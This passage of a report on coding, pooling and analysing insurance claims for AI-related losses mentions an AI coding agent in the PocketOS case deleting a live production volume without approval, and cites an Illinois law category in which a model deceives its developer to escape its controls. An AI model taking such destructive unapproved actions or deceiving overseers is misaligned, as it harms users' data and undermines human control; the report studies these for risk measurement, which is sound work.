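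For example, an employee might order 10,000 parts instead of 1,000, and an AI purchasing agent that should have caught the mistake might approve the order. The coder should record both the typing error and the agent's failure to catch it. If the only AI involved had corrected the spelling in the order, its role would be background. Coders should not assign percentages of blame, because few files contain enough evidence to distinguish 40% from 60%.

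AI can also have two roles in one loss. If a criminal uses a cloned voice to fool a bank's AI phone agent into making a transfer, AI is both the tool and a cause. If the coder could choose only one role, the record would omit either the fraud technique or the weakness in the bank's system.

An exclusion's wording should not affect these entries. An insurer may be able to refuse a claim because the loss loosely "arose out of" AI, even though AI made no material difference. The coder would then enter "background" as AI's role and record the exclusion under the insurance response. It helps if the person coding the cause does not know whether the insurer paid, because a refusal that mentions AI could lead them to overestimate AI's role.

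Many claims close before anyone proves what happened. The AI Incident Database accepts "alleged" harm, as Richards and colleagues note, so it can include events early. A claims dataset can do the same if it gives each important finding a status: alleged, supported by records, established by a court or independent investigation, or rejected. It should also record who made each allegation, since a plaintiff, a vendor and an insurer have different reasons to blame AI.

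Neither a settlement nor an insurer's refusal to pay should change an allegation's status. Companies often settle without admitting anything, and an insurer's refusal may depend only on what the complaint alleged. Even a judgment may resolve only part of the question. The Air Canada decision established that the chatbot gave wrong information, but it did not establish why the chatbot did so.

Researchers can then report a range. If AI's role is established or supported by records in 40 claims and alleged in another 25, AI had a role in 40 to 65 claims, not counting those where its role is unknown. Reporting only the higher figure would treat every allegation as true. The lower figure is also incomplete because it leaves out failures that nobody had the money to investigate.

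When new facts arrive, the coder should add a new dated version of the record and keep the old one. Someone coding the PocketOS deletion on 26 April 2026 would have entered permanent data loss. After Railway recovered the data, the correct entry became harm that was later reversed, while the entries for the agent's behaviour stayed the same. Without the old version, nobody could reproduce an analysis done before the recovery.

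An updated loss amount should replace the earlier one. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision gives the example of a bank that sets aside €1 million for a legal case and settles it a year later for €1.2 million. The total loss is €1.2 million, but adding the two amounts would give €2.2 million.

The definitions may also change, for instance if insurers start to separate agents from chatbots. The project should then recode a sample of old claims under the new definitions. If recoding raises the number of AI failures in the sample by 30%, a similar rise in the next year's data probably reflects the new definitions.

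### PocketOS, Air Canada and Arup in the scheme

These entries rely on public accounts, so an insurer with the full files could fill in more of them.

| Field | PocketOS | *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Arup |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's role | Cause | Cause | Tool |
| Model and version | Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, according to the founder | Unknown | Unknown |
| Autonomy and permissions | Acted without approval, with a token that could delete production data | Answered customers directly; other permissions unknown | Criminals controlled the AI |
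| Failure and contributing causes | Agent deleted a live volume; broad token and no delay on deletion | Chatbot misstated the fare policy; answers not reliably tied to that policy | No known AI failure; criminals impersonated executives |
| Harm type | Lost data and interrupted business | Financial loss to a customer | Financial loss through fraud |
| Loss amount | Unknown | CAD 812.02 awarded | About $25 million |
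| Near miss or harm | Harm, with the data later recovered | Harm | Harm |
| Insurance response | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Evidence quality | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Coder's confidence | Role known; some causes disputed | Role known; technical cause unknown | Role probable; technical details unknown |

The evidence scores for PocketOS and Air Canada come from Leung and colleagues. Arup's score uses the same scale but is provisional because CER does not cover that kind of fraud.

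A conventional cause-of-loss code would put each case in a reasonable category but still mislead researchers. Insurers would probably file the PocketOS case under "data loss", alongside failed disks and ransomware, where someone studying AI agents would not find it.

The Air Canada chatbot case would fall under "misrepresentation", along with wrong answers from human staff, so researchers could not use that category to compare how often chatbots and people make such mistakes. The award was also so small that the airline probably had no reason to claim on its insurance. Without a claim, insurers would have no record to classify, however good their coding scheme.

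An insurer would code the Arup deepfake loss as "funds transfer fraud", which also includes fraud by forged email. If criminals switched from emails to deepfakes and stole the same amount, the totals under that code would not change. Coding the loss as "AI failure" would be a different error, because the AI may have worked exactly as the criminals wanted.

### How to test whether coders agree

Two people should code the same claims independently before anyone relies on the results. Suppose they judge whether each of 100 claims is AI-related. The first marks 20 and the second marks 25:

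| | Second coder: AI-related | Second coder: not AI-related | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: AI-related | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| First coder: not AI-related | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 85 claims, but they would often agree even if they assigned the labels at random, because most claims are not AI-related. The chance that both would say yes is 0.20 × 0.25, or 0.05, and the chance that both would say no is 0.80 × 0.75, or 0.60. Their expected agreement by chance is therefore 0.65.

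Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders improved on chance, as a share of the largest improvement possible:

κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the table, where kappa is 0.57, both coders marked only 15 of the 30 claims that at least one of them marked as AI-related. A researcher could therefore count anywhere from 15 to 30 AI-related claims, depending on which coder's judgements they used and how they settled disagreements.

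With a sample of 100, this kappa also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from roughly 0.37 to 0.77, so the coders' true reliability could be poor or fairly good.

Simple agreement is even less informative when AI-related claims are rare. If two coders each marked two of 100 claims as AI-related but chose different ones, they would agree on 96% of claims without agreeing on any AI case. Kappa would be slightly below zero. A test sample should therefore include extra claims that are likely to involve AI. Because kappa depends on how common each label is, the researchers should also publish how they chose the sample.

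Researchers need to test agreement between coders on each field separately, because coders may agree almost perfectly on the type of harm but hardly at all on the cause. For evidence scores, weighted kappa can treat a disagreement between 2 and 3 as less serious than one between 0 and 3. Where coders can select several causes, the researchers should calculate agreement for each cause.

According to the AI Incident Database, two CSET annotators classified every incident independently, and others reviewed the results. Review can correct mistakes, but it doesn't measure how much the annotators agreed. A project can calculate kappa, a standard measure of agreement, only if it keeps each annotator's original classifications.

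After the first test, the coders should discuss their disagreements, clarify the definitions and repeat the test on new claims, because reusing the same 100 would partly measure how well they remember the discussion. They should also code some older claims whose cause later became clear from vendor logs or a court case, without seeing that evidence. These claims are one of the few ways to find out when two coders agree but are both wrong.

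### Coding with language models

A language model could read far more files than a team of specialists. Trout and colleagues write that such models "excel at turning unstructured data into structured data", but they give no accuracy figures for insurance claims. An insurer would have to test a model on its own files, and high overall accuracy could be misleading.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 claims, 200 are AI-related. A model correctly flags 190 of these and wrongly flags 3% of the rest, or 294 claims. It classifies about 97% of all claims correctly, compared with 98% for a program that never flags anything, and only 39% of the claims it flags are AI-related.

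This model could still save a lot of work, because people would read only 484 flagged files to find 190 AI-related claims. The ten it missed would be much harder to find, since reviewers who checked a random 500 of the unflagged files would most likely find one or none. The insurer should therefore report how many known AI claims the model flags as well as how many of its flags are correct.

A model cannot recover a fact that is missing from the claim file. If an adjuster never asked whether an agent sent a command, the correct entry is "unknown", and the test should include many such files to check whether the model enters something else. Requiring the model to quote the passage behind each entry, as GMF coders can do, would make entries the file doesn't support easier to catch.

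The insurer should also record which model and instructions it used to classify claims, and reclassify a fixed set of old claims whenever it changes either. A better model could find more AI-related claims in the same files, which would look like a rise in AI failures. Human specialists should code a random sample without seeing the model's answers. A second run of the same model can't replace this check, since both runs may misread a file in the same way.

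### A minimum set for claims staff

Asking adjusters to complete all ten fields for every claim would probably fail. CSET applied its taxonomy, which has 70 criteria by Perset and colleagues' count, to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. CSET does not cite workload as the reason in its notes, but a large insurer handles far more than 300 claims in two years.

More detail can also make the data worse. In its response to the European banking proposals, ORX warned that companies might apply very detailed categories inconsistently and so create a "false sense of accuracy". Trout and colleagues report a similar concern from their reviewers, who suggest that an AI reporting system should focus on general types of agent failure and leave out industry-specific details.

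The insurer already has some of the ten fields, including its payment, the policy and its decision. Claims staff would need to add only these:

1. AI's role, with "none" and "unknown" as separate answers.
2. The name of the AI product and, if anyone knows it, the model and version.
3. One sentence on what the AI did and what it had permission to do.
4. Whether the event was a near miss or caused harm.
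5. Who holds the logs, and whether the insurer has seen them.

Staff would answer the first question for every claim and the others only if AI had, or might have had, a role. At 30 seconds per claim, answering the first question for 10,000 claims would take about 83 hours. If 300 of those claims needed the other four answers, at ten minutes per claim, that would add 50 hours. Completing all ten fields for every claim, at 20 minutes per claim, would take more than 3,300 hours.

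Specialists could then complete the remaining fields for the largest AI losses, all recorded near misses and a random sample of the rest. Choosing claims by size alone, as the Basel threshold does, would miss failures like Air Canada's, where a small award could reveal a fault affecting thousands of customers. The random sample should include some claims marked "none" or "unknown", because adjusters are most likely to have missed AI's role in those.

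## How to pool claims and match them to public incident records

A well-coded claim is most useful when researchers can compare it with others, which other insurers may hold. If PocketOS and the Railway customer who lost a volume eleven days earlier had filed claims with different insurers, a pool could have brought the two claims together. Public records could then have added facts neither insurer had, such as the change Railway later made.

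### Why one insurer's claims are too few

Suppose 2,000 of an insurer's customers run AI agents, and each year an agent deletes important data at one in every 1,000 of these companies. The insurer can expect two claims a year, but has about a 14% chance of receiving none and about the same chance of receiving four or more. A jump from two claims to four would therefore be weak evidence that agents had become more dangerous. Ten insurers of that size could expect 20 claims in total, and would almost never receive 40 unless something had changed.

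Pooling claims matters more for AI than for many other risks because customers of different insurers often depend on the same few models. A fault in one model could cause one puzzling claim at each of a dozen insurers.

Insurers have a commercial reason to keep their claims data private, because better data helps them price more accurately than their competitors. The largest insurer also gains the least from sharing. If it has 60 of the market's 100 AI claims and a newcomer has five, a full exchange gives the largest insurer 40 new claims and the newcomer 95.

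Trout and colleagues expect this pricing advantage to fade quickly in AI, since the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. But this pace also weakens the case for a pool. If claims go out of date within months, most would be outdated before they closed, so an AI pool would have to accept claims when companies first report them and correct the entries later. AIUC, where Trout works, also has an interest in a pool, since a young company with few claims has more to gain from one than an established insurer does.

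### Three earlier pools

After talks with cyber insurers about their lack of loss data, the US Department of Homeland Security took up the idea in 2014 of a national repository where companies would report cyber incidents anonymously. A working group of insurers, corporate security chiefs and other specialists published three papers on it in 2015. The group proposed 16 categories of data, including the incident's contributing causes, the security control that failed and the cost. These categories are close to what an AI safety researcher would want. The group also discussed obstacles, including doubts about anonymity and the fear of helping competitors. The department held a workshop on the design in 2016, but the repository never opened.

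Seven insurers, including AIG, Beazley, Chubb and Travelers, founded CyberAcuView in 2021. Members contribute their cyber data and receive analysis of the combined data.

Banks have shared loss data for much longer. They set up ORX in 2002 to exchange records of operational losses such as fraud, processing errors and system failures. Its members, now roughly 100 financial firms, report losses of €20,000 or more under common definitions. ORX removes the names and returns the combined data to the members.

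| Pool | Members | Data | Who has access | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security repository | None, because it never opened | 16 proposed categories, including causes and costs | Nobody | The design papers |
| CyberAcuView | Cyber insurers | Members' cyber policy and claims data | Members, as analysis | What it chooses to publish |
| ORX | Banks and some insurers | Individual losses of €20,000 or more | Members, without names | Summary reports and the reporting standards |

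AI insurers lack the incentive that banks had to share loss data. Under Basel II, a bank that wanted to use its own model to calculate capital for operational risk had to take other firms' losses into account, so it needed outside data from a source such as ORX. A regulator could create a similar incentive by asking insurers to support their AI prices or reserves with data beyond their own claims.

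Both pools that opened belong to their contributors, and neither lets the public examine individual losses. Three cases are too few to prove that insurers will share only in private, but someone designing an AI pool should expect that the terms that attract insurers will tend to keep safety researchers out.

### Who should run a pool and who should contribute

An industry-owned pool would probably be the quickest to set up, because its members could settle the terms among themselves. A regulator could compel insurers to contribute, but companies may reveal less to a body that can fine them. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that few systems are meant both to help people learn from failures and to hold companies accountable, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. Companies would not have to fear punishment from a university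 or non-profit, but neither could compel insurers to contribute.

A reasonable compromise would be for insurers to fund the pool and an independent body to run it. The founding agreement would give researchers access, since adding it later would require the consent of insurers that had joined on other terms.

The pool should also accept data from outside insurance. Wei and Heim describe a study of collisions between wildlife and aircraft, in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the Federal Aviation Administration's database and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported. Brokers and model vendors could do the same for AI. A broker may know that a client's cyber claim and its tech E&O claim came from the same event, and a vendor may have the logs. According to Trout and colleagues, some major brokers are already building their own datasets.

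More contributors will also produce more duplicates. To find them without telling the pool which companies claimed, each contributor could send an independent trustee only the company's registration number and the date of the loss. The trustee would return an event number, using the same number for claims from the same company with nearly the same date. The contributor would then send the details of the claim to the pool under that number, so the trustee would not see them.

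This method would not link PocketOS's claim to a claim that a rental company made on its own policy for the same outage. Someone would have to notice that the details were similar.

### Anonymity when cases are few

A company may still be identifiable after its name is removed. Anyone who followed the news would recognise PocketOS in a record of a coding agent deleting a car rental software company's database in April 2026.

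Suppose a pool has 200 claims from one year and publishes the month, industry, AI product and type of harm for each. With 12 months, ten industries, eight products and six types of harm, there are 5,760 possible combinations, so most claims would be the only one with their combination. If the pool published only the quarter and one of five broad industries, there would be 20 combinations with an average of ten claims each. Companies would be much harder to identify, but researchers couldn't see which product was involved or what type of harm occurred.

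Totals can also reveal individual companies' claims. If a pool reports 20 claims in an industry but breaks down only 19 by type of harm, readers can work out the missing type. If only two insurers sell a particular kind of AI cover, each can subtract its own claims from the total to find the other's.

A pool could handle this by offering different levels of access. The public would get broad totals, with small groups merged. Approved researchers could work with the full coded records on the pool's own computers and take away only results that staff had checked for identifying details. National statistics offices already give researchers access to confidential data this way. The trustee should also keep a link between each record and its original claim file, which the anesthesia project did not do, so that researchers could put new questions to the insurer.

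### Competition law

Competitors that exchange business data risk breaking antitrust law, because the data could help them coordinate prices. In the US, the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts the business of insurance from most federal antitrust law where the states regulate it, unless insurers use boycotts, coercion or intimidation. Trout and colleagues conclude that antitrust law does not prevent US insurers from pooling claims, and that the main obstacle is each insurer's wish to keep an advantage over its competitors. They do think antitrust law hinders agreements on policy wording and minimum security requirements, and they want reinsurers, industry bodies and regulators to lead that work.

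The exemption might not protect a pool that included AI developers. It covers only the business of insurance, not everything an insurer does, and courts decide what qualifies partly by whether an arrangement involves companies outside the industry. EU insurers had an exemption for compiling loss data together, but it expired in 2017, so they must now assess each exchange under the ordinary rules.

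In any country, an independent operator should collect the data, and insurers should contribute past losses but not planned prices or decisions about whom to insure. US antitrust agencies used to offer a "safety zone" for some information exchanges in health care. It required at least five contributors, none supplying more than 25% of the data behind any statistic, and data more than three months old. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, but the thresholds are still a useful starting point.

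### Proposals for shared AI data

Trout and colleagues propose an industry database, similar to CyberAcuView, that would combine public reports with data from insurers' customers. They also propose a voluntary, anonymous reporting system and suggest that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, host it. AI developers, their individual employees, businesses that use AI and insurers could all submit reports.

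CSIS proposes that companies voluntarily report routine incidents to NIST, and that a new law require them to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Fathom, a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed organisations to verify AI systems, sponsored the CSIS report. The report's separate recommendation to license such organisations bears most directly on Fathom's interests, but CSIS also expects the incident database to collect their findings. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers will do much for AI safety, also want regulators to require standardised reporting, so the case for better incident data does not depend on Fathom.

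The Brussels think tank Bruegel has proposed a public EU registry of AI incidents. According to CSIS, Bruegel describes the registry as infrastructure for the insurance market. Public access would help researchers, but it could also make companies more guarded about what they report.

More modestly, Trout and colleagues also suggest that US insurers add a supplement on AI cover to their annual filings, as they already do for cyber. If claims staff already recorded AI's role, insurers could also report how many claims involved AI as a cause, a tool or a failed product, at little extra cost.

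Supporters and critics disagree about whether reporting would raise or lower companies' legal risk. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that reports could lead to lawsuits and that broad requirements could produce a lot of useless information. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that supports a federal database, argued that taking part would reduce the risk, because a company could show that it had learned from reported incidents and made improvements. Jeanmarie's argument applies to companies that fix their problems, but if a company reported a danger and then did nothing, the report could help prove negligence.

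CSIS and McGregor also disagree about where to start. CSIS thinks AI incidents are easier to share than cyber incidents, because reporting that a system made up a medical code does not help an attacker. McGregor advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, because governments already have experience collecting security data and the politics are easier. CSIS is considering what attackers could learn from a report, and McGregor what plaintiffs could. Some incidents raise both concerns. For example, a detailed report of EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, could have helped attackers before Microsoft fixed it and customers' lawyers afterwards.

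### How aviation's confidentiality bargain works

Both NIST proposals are modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers send NASA reports of mistakes and dangerous situations. NASA's analysts may phone the person who sent a report for more detail before they remove the identifying information. NASA then returns the date-stamped part of the form with the person's name on it, and can add the anonymous report to a searchable public database.

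If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they can prove they sent NASA a report within ten days. The protection covers only unintentional violations, not crimes or accidents, and only pilots who have had no FAA violation in the previous five years.

The bargain works because the FAA controls the penalty pilots fear, and because pilots report to NASA, which cannot punish them. CSIS puts the number of reports at tens of thousands a year and thinks regulators would not otherwise hear about these near misses.

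AI companies mainly fear lawsuits from their customers, which NIST has no power to prevent. CSIS says the voluntary track needs no legislation and would offer companies a "safe harbor", but acknowledges that protecting reports from plaintiffs' demands or public-records requests would require a law. Without one, NIST could offer little more than anonymity, which would not much help a company whose failure had been in the news.

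A voluntary database might therefore work best at first for near misses that never became public. For example, an engineer might report that an agent tried to delete a customer's data but a 48-hour delay saved it. No injured customer would be able to sue, and the database would fill a gap in insurers' records.

### What Congress is considering

A bill in Congress, H.R. 9333, would create part of such a system. Representative Ross introduced it with two colleagues on 18 June 2026 (U.S. Congress, *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, 2026), and the House Science Committee approved it a week later (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). No later vote had been reported by early December 2026. A similar bill cleared the same committee in September 2024 (AIP, *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, 2024) but never became law.

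Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), NIST would set up a national database of AI "flaws", or adapt an existing one. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows an AI system to violate a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone is harmed. For incidents, the bill would only have NIST bring experts together to agree on definitions and consider whether voluntary tracking would be useful and worth the cost. NIST would report to Congress within three years.

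A flaw database could still help researchers interpret claims. If it had an entry for agents using a hosting company's delete command without any delay, insurers could attach that entry's number to every related claim. Researchers could then look up what could go wrong and use the claims to find how often it had led to insured losses and what they cost. The bill would also allow a university or research institution to run the database, which might make it easier for outsiders to use.

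Trout and colleagues suggest NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as a possible host for an incident database, but NIST would need money to run one. Congress gave the centre no more than $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Roll Call reports that a separate bill would authorise $20 million a year, which its sponsor called "insufficient".

Another bill, introduced on 25 June, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). These reports would reveal little about insurance claims because they would cover capabilities rather than losses.

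### What public records already hold

The AI Incident Database is probably the most useful public source for matching claims. Its editors group reports of the same event under one incident number, and anyone can download the whole collection. But Wei and Heim note that most of its leading contributors come from civil society, not from the companies whose systems failed.

The OECD's monitor searches the web for news reports and classifies them. It can find events quickly, but it depends on what journalists choose to cover. Bloomberg Government reports that incidents in the OECD's database rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025. Greater media interest in AI could explain some of that increase.

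Reporting laws are starting to create official records as well. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does an Illinois law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares the three laws, which all apply to developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with a very large amount of computing power. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers a wider range of companies because it applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine.

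| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread breach or critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | No general access to reports |
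| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services | Reports exempt from records requests; anonymised annual summary |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual public reports in the version signed in December 2025 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Reports exempt from records requests; anonymised annual summary for the legislature and governor |

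Few ordinary insurance claims would appear in these records. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or bodily injury, one after someone gains unauthorised access to a model and the other after its developer loses control of it. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The PocketOS deletion fits none of them. The fourth kind may cause no financial loss, so it could appear in the state's records without producing a claim.

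The reports may also be very short. Illinois requires the date, the reason the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. IRMI, an insurance information service, lists the same three items for New York, along with whether the developer was using the model internally. Neither list includes the cost or the cause. The public can also report incidents in both states, so a researcher with access to the reports would need to know who wrote each one.

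Researchers have no official summaries yet. California's first is due in January 2027 and Illinois's by 1 January 2029. *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025) describes annual reports from the new state office, but those reports could not begin before the law takes effect. In Europe, an amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Trout and colleagues also expect that much of the European data will be available only to regulators.

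Officials may be able to share more than they publish. Illinois can pass incident reports to the federal government and to "appropriate State agencies", which might include its insurance regulator. That regulator could then ask insurers whether they had received related claims, without making the reports or the claims public.

A federal law could also interrupt the state records. Illinois will let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, even if it doesn't require reports to the state. Davis Polk, a law firm, describes a similar option in New York. If developers switched, the number of incidents in the state summaries would fall even if AI had not become safer.

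### Matching one claim

The following case is invented. Larkfield, a freight broker, uses an AI agent to book lorries. On 3 March 2026 the agent misreads a supplier's email and cancels 410 confirmed bookings. Larkfield's customers demand compensation, and its insurer pays $600,000 under a tech E&O policy. The adjuster records the system only as "booking software". A trade newspaper reports that an agent at an unnamed freight broker cancelled hundreds of bookings, and names the AI product. An editor adds the story to the AI Incident Database.

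The insurer should download the public database and search its own copy for a match. If its staff searched the database's website instead, they could reveal details of a confidential claim to whoever runs the site.

The search can start with a few facts that appear in both records. For each one, the analyst estimates how often it would agree if the records described the same event, and how often if they described different events. Dividing the first figure by the second shows how strongly the agreement supports a match:

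| Fact that agrees | Same event | Different events | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date within three days | 90% | 1% | 90 |
| Industry | 90% | 5% | 18 |
| Kind of failure | 80% | 5% | 16 |
| AI product | 60% | 10% | 6 |

Suppose the public database has 1,500 incidents and the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that Larkfield's is among them. Before comparing any details, the odds that a particular record is the right one are about 1 to 15,000. If all four facts agree, the analyst multiplies the odds by each ratio:

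(1 / 15,000) × 90 × 18 × 16 × 6 ≈ 10.4

The adjuster wrote only "booking software", so the analyst cannot yet compare the product. The first three facts alone give odds of about 1.7 to 1 in favour of a match, a probability of 63%, which is too uncertain. If the product also matched, the odds would rise to about 10 to 1, or 91%. The insurer could ask Larkfield which product it used. This difference in the odds is one reason to record the product's name when the claim first arrives.

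The calculation assumes that the facts are independent, which is only roughly true. Some kinds of failure are much more common in freight than elsewhere, for example, so the calculation overstates the evidence from agreement on both facts. A person should read both records and look for a distinctive detail, such as the number of cancelled bookings, before confirming the match. They should leave uncertain pairs marked as "possible", because a false match could attach Larkfield's $600,000 loss to a product that had nothing to do with it.

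### Protecting the insured company

The insurer should not publish the link, even though neither record names Larkfield. A customer whose lorries disappeared on 3 March would recognise the newspaper story. If the pool's record included the public incident number, that customer could look up what the insurer had concluded about the cause and how much it had paid, and use both in a lawsuit.

The trustee could hold the link instead:

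1. The insurer confirms the match and sends the trustee the claim's event number and the public incident number, without any other details.
2. The trustee checks whether another insurer has already linked a claim to the same public incident.
3. The insurer copies useful facts from the public record into the coded claim, but leaves out the public incident number and any wording that someone could search for.
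4. Approved researchers see the combined record on the pool's computers, with "early 2026" instead of the date and a range instead of the exact loss.
5. The pool publishes only totals, such as the share of AI claims that also appear in public databases.

The second step matters because two public records, or two claims, can describe the same event. If the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both covered Larkfield's cancellations, the trustee would need to list their entries under one event number.

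Insurers would also need policyholders' permission to pool their claims and match them to public incident records. They could ask for it in the policy, before anyone knows whether a loss will be embarrassing, and explain who will see the data. A company that objected to matching could still let its claim count toward the totals.

Each record contains facts that the other lacks:

| Fact | Larkfield's claim | Public record |
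|---|---|---|
| AI product | "Booking software" | Product and vendor named |
| What the agent did | Misread a supplier's email, then cancelled 410 bookings | Cancelled hundreds of bookings |
| Safeguards | Larkfield had not required approval for cancellations | Vendor says approval was off by default and has changed this |
| Similar cases | None known | Two other brokers describe the same problem |
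| Loss | $600,000 paid, plus the retention | Unknown |

The insurer learns that a default setting contributed to the loss and that other brokers had the same problem, so it can warn its other freight customers. It may also have grounds to recover some of the payment from the vendor. Researchers learn what the failure cost and why the agent cancelled the bookings, which the newspaper did not know.

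The public database would stay incomplete, because its editors could add the cause or the cost only if Larkfield agreed or the facts became public elsewhere, such as in court. The pool could still tell them, without identifying any case, which kinds of error it often finds in public records. For example, if vendors' default settings had contributed to a third of the matched claims but news reports rarely mentioned them, the editors would know to ask about settings when they next contacted a vendor.

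## How to draw conclusions from incomplete claims data

Pooling and matching give researchers more facts about each claim, but the number of claims can still fall while losses rise. A loss enters the count only if the company's insurance covers it, the company reports it and the insurer labels it as AI-related. For one year, the count is:

claims labelled AI = N × r × c × n × l

The figures below are invented.

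| Term | Year one | Year two | What can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| N: insured companies | 10,000 | 10,000 | Companies buying or dropping insurance |
| r: AI-related losses per company | 0.02 | 0.03 | How safe the systems are, and how much companies use them |
| c: share of losses covered | 0.6 | 0.2 | Exclusions and new affirmative cover |
| n: share of covered losses notified | 0.5 | 0.4 | Doubts about payment, higher retentions, fear of higher premiums |
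| l: share of notified losses labelled AI | 0.2 | 0.4 | New claim fields, trained adjusters, exclusions that prompt questions about AI |
| Claims labelled AI | 12 | About 10 | |

In year one the companies have 200 AI losses. Their policies cover 120, they report 60 of those, and insurers label 12 of the reported claims as AI losses. In year two the companies have 300 AI losses, but their policies cover only 60, they report 24, and insurers label about 10. The number of labeled claims falls even though losses rise by half.

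If c, n and l had stayed the same, insurers would have labelled 18 claims in year two, and the count would have risen by half, as losses did. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that stable biases in public data also cancel out when researchers compare two periods. A low but stable reporting rate therefore distorts a trend less than a changing one.

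The number of labeled claims also varies by chance. If insurers label 12 claims a year on average, they will label between 6 and 19 in about 96% of years, so a drop from 12 to 10 would mean little even if nothing else had changed.

Even a perfect estimate of r would not measure how safe the AI systems are. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes the level of activity, such as miles driven, from the level of care, such as how cautiously someone drives. Losses per company rose by half in year two, but if companies also gave their agents twice as many tasks, losses per task fell by a quarter.

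### How size and timing distort the record

Insurers' files usually leave out losses below the retention, which can change from year to year. Suppose six companies lose $40,000, $60,000, $80,000, $120,000, $200,000 and $400,000. With a $50,000 retention, five of them could claim. If insurers raised the retention to $100,000 the next year and the losses stayed the same, only three could, and the number of claims would fall by 40%. A researcher can correct for this by counting only losses above $100,000 in both years, but would then learn nothing about the smaller ones.

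Claims for workplace injuries have a similar gap. *Characterising the Burden of Work-Related Injuries in South Australia* cites a national survey in which only 35.9% of injured workers received compensation in 2010, compared with 80% of those whose injuries kept them off work for more than a week. The paper also says payments may have fallen partly because a rule change limited the payment of full earnings to the first 13 weeks. A new AI sublimit could similarly reduce payments for AI losses.

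Recent years tend to look safer than they were, because some claims have yet to arrive. Suppose that by the end of 2026, insurers have received 20 claims for AI losses that occurred that year. If 40% of claims normally arrive that quickly, the eventual total should be about 50. But if companies rushed to report their losses before an exclusion took effect, the 20 might be 80% of the total, which would then be only 25.

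The right correction for reporting delay also depends on the type of failure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean delay of 170 days for autonomous vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, and a median of one day for deepfake incidents since 2021. A mean and a median are not directly comparable, but the same correction would clearly not suit both types of incident.

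Waiting for claims to close would avoid some of this guesswork, but the results would be out of date. Trout and colleagues estimate that one cycle of developing an AI agent, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months, compared with about ten years for a car. If claims take five years to close, as in the anesthesia project, developers will go through about seven cycles before a claim closes. Researchers should therefore include open claims and group all claims by the date of the loss and the model version, not by the date the claim closed.

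A few very large claims can dominate the average. If 99 claims cost $50,000 each and one costs $20 million, the average is about $250,000, although the typical claim is still $50,000. If each claim has a 1% chance of being that large, a set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. In that case, the average would be $50,000, and researchers would underestimate the expected cost by about four-fifths. They should report the median and the largest claims alongside the total.

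Large AI claims may also be getting larger. Trout and colleagues contrast Air Canada's chatbot case with a lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that says it lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false statements in Google's AI search results. Two cases cannot establish a trend, but they show why past averages might not predict future losses well.

Liability claims also depend on how willing people are to sue. Trout and colleagues cite a report that US consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140% from 2024. The increase may have occurred because more people were harmed, because lawyers found legal theories that worked, or because people sued over older harms. Sorting the suits by the date of the alleged harm would help separate these explanations. The count also depends on how "AI-related" is defined. When Trout and colleagues selected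 suits involving generative or frontier AI from a university database, they found only 173 from 2023 through 2025.

### Missing data on AI use

Insurers seldom know how much their customers use AI, so a company testing one agent counts the same as one running thousands. According to Trout and colleagues, anecdotal data from AIUC's partners suggest that use typically jumps when a company moves from a pilot to everyday operations.

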